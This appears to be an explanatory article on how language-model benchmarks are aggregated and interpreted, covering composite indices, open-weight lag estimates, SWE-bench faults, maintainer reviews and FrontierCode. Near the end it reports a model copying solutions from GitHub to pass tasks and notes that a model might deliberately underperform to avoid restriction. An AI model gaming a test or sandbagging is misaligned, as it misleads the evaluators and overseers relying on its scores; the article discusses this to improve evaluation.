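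Artificial Analysis runs the evaluations itself. It retries a failed request up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent failures. A closed model may lose points if all its providers block a question, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. More often, a model has no score at all. Raschka (2026) maintains a gallery of 110 language models and found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of them on November 2. Some totals are estimates used while an evaluation is pending.

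Raschka also lists category scores, which can be far from the total. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In April, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) listed Kimi K2.6 at 54 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. By June, version 4.1 had dropped one evaluation, replaced others and changed the weighting. Artificial Analysis (2026) then gave DeepSeek 44 and Kimi 43. Both models seemed to lose about 10 points, and their order reversed, although gaps of 1 or 2 points are too small to settle which is better.

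The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead fits a scale like the one in item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of items. The fit estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope, so nobody sets the weights by hand. A model without scores on some benchmarks is rated on the others, which makes the index broader but leaves it exposed to selective reporting.

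### How far open-weight models lag

Analysts often use these indices to estimate how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones. They find the first closed model to reach an open model's score and count the time between the two. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, about three months behind the best public closed models. Earlier that year, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on the same index and found a lag of 3.4 months.

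Other ways of pooling usually give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own index. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates a lag for each of 18 benchmarks and averages them. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate for cybersecurity alone.

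| What the estimate pools | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | about 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Lags on 18 separate benchmarks | just under 5 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. But the public and private figures come from the same analysis, and open models lag about four months further behind on private questions than on public ones. Leaked questions or developers' efforts to do well on well-known tests could explain this.

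The Doubleword analysis also shows how an index can hide opposite trends. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags grew moderately, so the average lag stayed almost flat. In the title, Doubleword forecast that an open model would be at the frontier on December 3, the same day for which Raschka estimated a three-month lag.

In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, goes further and advocates not averaging across an evaluation suite. Lambert argues that the best models are so close that an average can completely hide a dramatic difference on one evaluation. That is a good reason to publish the separate scores. Someone who has to choose one model still needs to weight those scores somehow, and a lag of "three months" describes the gap under one particular set of weights.

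### Is there one underlying ability?

A single index makes most sense if models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Subramani and colleagues found that this largely holds across the subjects in MMLU. One well-chosen subject was enough to reach a correlation of at least 0.95 with the models' mean win rates on the whole test, and when subjects were chosen at random, 2.3 were enough on average. BigBenchLite, a more varied collection, required 21 of its 74 datasets.

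Jason Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, measures how many separate abilities a set of benchmarks seems to detect. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between models' scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$, the effective number of dimensions for $k$ benchmarks is

$$d = \frac{k^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}.$$

The sum includes each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. If all the benchmarks are perfectly correlated, $d$ is 1, and if they are uncorrelated, $d$ is $k$. For 295 models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, $d$ was only 2.1. It was 4.8 for the top half of these models, and 7.1 for 49 leading models on 31 more varied benchmarks.

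The figure is higher for strong models partly because leaving out the weak models removes the large differences that all the benchmarks agree on, and random errors in the remaining scores lower the correlations further. Even so, the higher figure means that a single number describes strong models less well. When Wang randomly split the 12 benchmarks into two groups of six, the groups had different leaders in 92% of 500 trials. Many of these disagreements are unsurprising because the scores were nearly tied, but they are a good reason not to give much weight to first place on a composite index.

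Meng and colleagues tested whether a single ability can account for progress over time. On a set of tasks from the evaluation group METR, recent gains seem to have shifted towards harder tasks. A Rasch model with one rising ability reproduces most of this shift, because strong models have little left to gain on easy tasks. Most of the shift could therefore occur without a new kind of capability.

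A smaller effect remained on LiveCodeBench. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from easy and medium problems only, then used it to predict results on hard ones. Models released since September 2024 did better than predicted, enough to raise a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The finding concerns one coding benchmark, and 18 of the 66 models come from OpenAI, so the models are not all independent examples. One ability therefore explains most of the difference between weak and strong models, but a good part of the difference among strong models is specific to the task.

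### Averaging over models

Some studies average pass rates over a set of models. This average measures how difficult an item or a whole benchmark is for those models. For a single item, it is the share of models that pass.

An average score across models depends on which models are included. If five models score 90%, 85%, 80%, 30% and 15%, their average is 60%, although none scores close to that. Replacing the weakest with another model that scores 90% raises the average to 75%, even though no model has improved.

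A high average doesn't guarantee that every member of the pool scores well. Twenty models could average 97% with one scoring 40% and the other 19 scoring 100%. If the average were 50%, any one model could have a score from 0% to 100%.

The number of attempts can also distort the average. Meng and colleagues calculated their pooled rates of 83%, 45% and 18% by dividing all passes by all attempts. Most models made ten attempts per problem, but the reasoning models made one. The 32 reasoning models are nearly half of the 66 models, but if the other 34 all made ten attempts, the reasoning models account for only 9% of the total. The pooled rates therefore mostly describe the older, weaker models. Calculating each model's pass rate first and then averaging those rates would give all 66 models the same weight.

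### How much information a pool of models contains

Running 20 models on HumanEval's 164 items produces 3,280 grades. At a pass rate of 50%, the usual formula gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/3280}$, or 0.9 points. But models tend to fail the same hard items, so the design effect applies here too. With $M$ models, $N$ items and a correlation of $\rho$ between grades on the same item, the effective number of grades is

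$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MN}{1+(M-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,280 grades carry as much information as $3280/10.5$, or about 312, independent ones, and the standard error is 2.8 points. Adding models would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $N/\rho$, which is 328 here, so a much more precise estimate requires more items.

That standard error describes how the average of these 20 models would change on new items. To predict the average of other models, the evaluator has to treat the models as a sample too:

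$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{MN}.$$

The three variances describe differences between models, differences between items, and everything else, such as luck and a model's particular strengths.

*Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a real pool of this size. Its 20 models, with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters, scored from 3% to 73% pass@1 on HumanEval. The average is 35.4% and the standard deviation is 20 points, so the differences between models alone give the average a standard error of about 4.5 points, which adding items would barely reduce.

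Even this larger error bar applies only to models that could have been sampled in the same way. Hasan and colleagues chose popular open code models released between 2022 and 2024, so their average can't be used to predict the score of a model from late 2026, however many items they used. Related models also provide less information than unrelated ones, so an evaluator who wants to generalise should include models from many developers, not just many versions of a few models.

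### Comparing groups of models

Hasan and colleagues also compared their models in three groups by size.

| Parameters | Models | Average HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 billion | 7 | 34% |
| Over 1.5 and up to 3 billion | 5 | 23% |
| Over 3 and up to 10 billion | 8 | 44% |

The middle group did worse than the smallest one because it has several weak model families and lacks some of the strong ones. The result isn't evidence that going from 1 to 3 billion parameters makes a model worse. Eight families have more than one size in the study, and in all eight the larger models beat the smaller ones on HumanEval.

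Their significance test also counts each model more than once. It gives p = 0.034 for the effect of size group on pass@1, but treats 60 scores from 20 models on three benchmarks as independent. Using one average per model instead gives a p-value of about 0.29. Comparing sizes within families is much more informative, since all eight comparisons agree, which would happen less than 1% of the time if size made no difference.

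A group comparison can also mix the effect of the model with the effect of the method used to run it. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write English test questions for schools, which an automated evaluator then passed or failed. Three of the models used only an older procedure without the later self-review step, so differences in the overall averages could come from the model or the procedure. For controlled comparisons, the researchers used a separate run in which five models wrote fill-in-the-blank questions under the same rules. The five models' pass rates ranged from 82.8% to 96.7%.

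The same confusion affects comparisons over time. Meng and colleagues point out that newer models usually run with newer agent software on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, so the gains could come from the model or the software. The confusion can also affect comparisons by country. In Sassella and colleagues' study, none of the four Italian competitors of EngGPT2 has a reasoning mode, but four of the 11 international models do. A gap between the two groups' averages on competition mathematics may have more to do with reasoning than with country of origin.

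To find out whether a method works, an evaluator should therefore run the same models with and without it, on the same items with the same number of attempts, and average the within-model differences. The final row of the table describes this design.

| What the evaluator averages | Question the result answers | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at an item, as pass@1 or pass@k | How often does one attempt, or at least one of $k$, succeed? | Will the next attempt succeed? |
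| Items, with equal weights | What share of this benchmark does the model pass? | Is it equally good at every subject? |
| Subjects, with equal weights | How does it do on an average subject from this list? | How will it do on a user's own mix of questions? |
| Subjects or difficulty levels, with a stated mix | How would it do on work with that mix? | Would the order hold for a different mix? |
| Benchmark scores | How many points does it earn with these weights? | Which benchmark produced a lead? |
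| Ranks or wins | How often does it beat the other models in this table? | By how much, and would the order survive new entrants? |
| A fitted ability | Where does it stand if one ability explains the results? | What is it unusually good or bad at? |
| Pass rates of several models | How hard are these items for this set of models? | How good is any one of them? |
| Differences within models, with and without a method | Does the method help these models on average? | Does it help every model, or future ones? |

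## From a pass rate to a claim about ability

A benchmark score is good evidence that a model can fix a company's bugs if the tasks cover the company's work, if other tests of bug fixing give similar results, and if models with higher scores also do better on the job. Psychologists call these content, convergent and predictive validity. Most benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did not provide this evidence.

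| Evidence | What it means for bug fixing | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The tasks include finding the fault, repairing it and meeting the project's standards | Fewer than 10% of benchmarks use complete real-world tasks |
| Agreement | Other bug-fixing tests put the models in a similar order | 35.2% of articles compare the benchmark with similar ones |
| Prediction | Higher-scoring models produce more usable repairs or save more time | 31.2% of articles make a comparison with a more realistic setting |

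### Coverage of the work

Benchmark tasks often spell out what a programmer would normally have to work out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an announcement from the company behind the coding agent Devin, quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which the model must write a faster replacement for part of a network-analysis library. The prompt lists the features the model can leave out, describes the hidden checks and sets a target of at least a 5,000-fold speedup. A colleague's request would more likely be two lines long, and the programmer would have to find the project's conventions by reading its code.

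Other coding tests leave out different parts of the job. *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which tests code editing using requests from real users, notes that the problems in Aider Polyglot come from educational exercises. It also notes that most coding questions on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' replies, contain no code.

Programmers also have to test their code, and a benchmark that grades only programs does not measure this skill. The best model for writing programs may not be the best for testing them. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate, for example, how a plate bends under a load. The models wrote programs and, separately, tests that had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. The model that was best at writing programs succeeded in 87.1% of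 its attempts, but its success rate at writing tests was only 49.9%. The best model at writing tests reached 82.6%.

Coverage also depends on what makes the items hard. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) found that models failed more often on LiveCodeBench problems that involve more complex code. On HumanEval and MBPP, complexity explained almost none of the failures. The short functions in those benchmarks probably don't vary enough in complexity to show how well a model handles complex programs.

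### Agreement between coding benchmarks

In 2024, Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+ and on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. The correlation was 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Closed models and base models, which have had only pretraining, scored about the same on both, while many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench. Two others beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench.

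Jain and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data for the open models was too narrow. Leaked HumanEval items could produce the same pattern, and the comparison can't distinguish the two explanations. Fine-tuning still helped on both benchmarks, and it raised the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's LiveCodeBench score by 7.3 points.

Coding benchmarks still give conflicting results, as the scores of two models from 2026 show. The table's first row comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), and the other rows come from Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 announcement and *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

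| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Astra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 96.9% | 97.5% | −0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89.9% | 88.3% | 1.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 68.5% | 5.6 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 53.3% | 44.2% | 9.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 17.7% | 25.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 21.5% | 36.4 |

Both models score close to the ceiling in the first two rows, so they would look equally good to someone who saw only those rows. The evaluators used different agent software and reasoning settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

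The SWE-2 announcement compares seven models on four of these benchmarks. Rank correlations between the benchmarks, calculated from its scores, range from 0.54 to 0.82. The weakest model comes last on all four, and without it the range is 0.26 to 0.71. These figures are rough with only seven models, but they suggest that the rankings are much more consistent about which models are weak than about which is best.

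Cognition made its SWE-2 model by training Kimi K3 further, and the gain from that training carried over to the newer version of FrontierCode. SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on 2.0. SWE-2 can look like another model that does well only on older tests, because it leads on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 92.8% but gets 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and it drops from third to sixth of eight models between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0. However, Kimi K3 also does badly on the newer tests.

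Scores for different skills can also diverge within one benchmark. *DevBench* (2026) tested nine models in six programming languages. Scores for continuing a pattern in existing code had a rank correlation of 0.74 with scores for understanding the code's purpose, but the correlation between understanding its purpose and using library functions was only 0.16. On LiveCodeBench, every pair of tasks had a correlation above 0.88. Part of this difference may come from the choice of models, since the LiveCodeBench study included both very weak and very strong ones.

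### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

Maintainers of open-source projects review proposed changes and decide which ones to merge into the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They were not told who had written each change.

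Maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, has an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

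METR's intervals leave out the error in the adjustment, which is sizeable. The 68% is based on 47 human changes, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's standards. Others didn't fix the reported bug or broke something else in the program. The reasons for rejection show progress that the acceptance rate doesn't. Claude 4 Opus's changes were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

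The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable changes. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. But this result is weak, and it largely disappears when the analysis includes only the best models of their time.

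METR has other evidence that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to usefulness. In early 2025, it found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised METR and other experts. The best models could then solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. That score measured how often a model could finish a task alone, not how much time it saves someone who has to instruct it and check its work.

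### FrontierCode

FrontierCode's grader is meant to reflect maintainers' judgement. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers write the tasks for their own projects and list the criteria for grading a change. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it receives a weighted share of the points for all the criteria.

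Ordinary tests check whether the program works. Other software checks whether the change touches only the files it needs to, and whether the tests the model wrote fail on the original faulty code, as useful tests should. A language model reviews qualities such as readability.

One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line would go there. This fails a blocker, so the solution scores zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it and asked for a small correction.

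Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Some require the model to find problems that the request doesn't mention, such as the same bug in a related part of the program. Claude Opus 5.5 led Cognition's initial results with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

This doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of Fable's changes, because the score also includes points for quality. A solution can earn at most full marks, so at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met all the blockers. If those solutions earned 80% of the points on average, the share of solutions that met all the blockers would be 61%. The maintainers wrote the criteria but did not review each solution, so even that share is only an estimate of what they would accept.

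Cognition sells a coding agent and ranks its own models on the benchmark. It keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check whether the criteria are fair. Cognition's SWE-2 ranks sixth, which is some reassurance that the criteria don't favour the company's models.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers screened its 500 tasks for faults. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the models or the tasks limited the gain.

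Engineers examined 138 tasks that the o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One hidden test uses a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it uses any other name.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. A model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record.

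A model can still pass a faulty task if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the project introduced only in a later version. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some repairs when prompted. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. This argument is strongest for small gains near the top of the scale, since faulty tasks and memorized repairs can't easily explain a large rise, such as from 20% to 70%.

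OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The top score was already 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete solutions.

Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the tasks and discarded 89. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained, so the repaired benchmark can't rank the very best models, but it still separates weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which solved 87.2%. Differences can be larger on the 51 tasks in its Hard subset, where Gemini 3.8 Flash trails Claude Sonnet 5 by 29 points despite beating it by 1.7 points on the full set.

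### What MMLU and MATH leave out

MMLU lists four possible answers to each question, while a doctor has to come up with a diagnosis without such a list. Suppose a model can answer 60% of MMLU's questions without help, can narrow another 30% down to two options and has to guess among all four on the last 10%. It would score 77.5% on average on the multiple-choice test, but only about 60% if it had to write the answers itself. An evaluator can measure this difference by removing the options from a sample of questions and having someone grade the replies. Questions such as "Which of these is true?" need rewriting first, because they make no sense without the options.

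A good exam score also doesn't establish a general understanding of language. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks in invented languages, including Llama 3 70B, which had scored 79.5% on MMLU. The paper suggests that some established benchmarks may not measure what they are supposed to. But a model can answer many law and chemistry questions correctly without being good at learning a new language, so the result doesn't undermine MMLU as a test of exam knowledge.

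The MATH grader checks only the final answer, not the working, so a model can get credit for spotting a pattern, making two errors that cancel out, or guessing. Many of the rare AIME successes in Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe's study were guesses. The benchmark also can't include problems such as "Prove that there are infinitely many primes", which ask for an argument rather than a final answer.

A claim that a model can reason mathematically needs evidence from the steps the model writes out. If a model scores 90% and a mathematician finds valid reasoning in 45 of 50 correct answers, the model gave a sound solution to an estimated 81% of the problems (90% of 90%). Evidence that a model can write proofs has to come from tasks that ask for proofs, with experts or proof-checking software grading them.

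### The case for benchmarks

The more realistic methods take a lot of human work. FrontierCode's developers spent over 40 hours on each task, or more than 5,000 hours for 132 tasks. A study like METR's needs new reviews from maintainers for every new model. An automated test suite can grade any number of models without further human work, and other evaluators can repeat the test.

Large differences between models also tend to persist on similar tests. Cognition tested eight models on both versions of FrontierCode, and 24 of the 28 pairs of models stayed in the same order. The four pairs that switched order had been within 3 points of each other on the older version. METR recommends treating benchmark scores as one piece of evidence about how useful a model will be, and doesn't advise against using them to compare models.

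Models that score well on one test tend to score well on many others, so a test that is easy to run can give a rough idea of a model's general level. This doesn't prove that the tests measure the same ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also increase together, because both depend on age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* finds that the main factor behind benchmark scores largely tracks the number of parameters in a model. The paper's statistical method, which separates size from ability, predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that doesn't separate them.

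### What a low score can show

A pass proves that a model can do a task at least once under the test's conditions, provided the grader is right and the model did the work itself. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model copied solutions from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

A failure proves much less, because the prompt may have been poor, the budget too small or the task faulty. A model may also deliberately underperform, for example if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

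Tools can make a large difference. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Zheng and colleagues rated o4-mini-high at 2,116 without tools, on the scale used for human contestants. They cite reports of ratings above 2,700 for such models with access to program execution and web search. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 solved 90.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts when it had to write the program in one go, and 96.5% when it could run and revise it. However, some results got worse when models could run code.

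Some tasks that no single-pass attempt had solved became solvable when the models could run their code. But Hamdi and colleagues made only five attempts per task in each setting, so luck could explain some of these cases. If all $n$ independent attempts at a task fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails every one of a set of independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 45% after five attempts and 3% after 100. This bound applies only to the prompt, budget and tools used in the test, and more attempts with them can't show what the model would achieve with a better setup.

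A buyer who plans to use the same setup as the test can rely on a low score. Before claiming that a model lacks an ability, however, an evaluator has to try better prompts, larger budgets and suitable tools, and confirm that a person can solve the failed tasks from the same instructions. This difference matters when developers use benchmarks for safety decisions, as OpenAI does with coding tests, because a test that underestimates a model could lead its developer to release it with too few safeguards.
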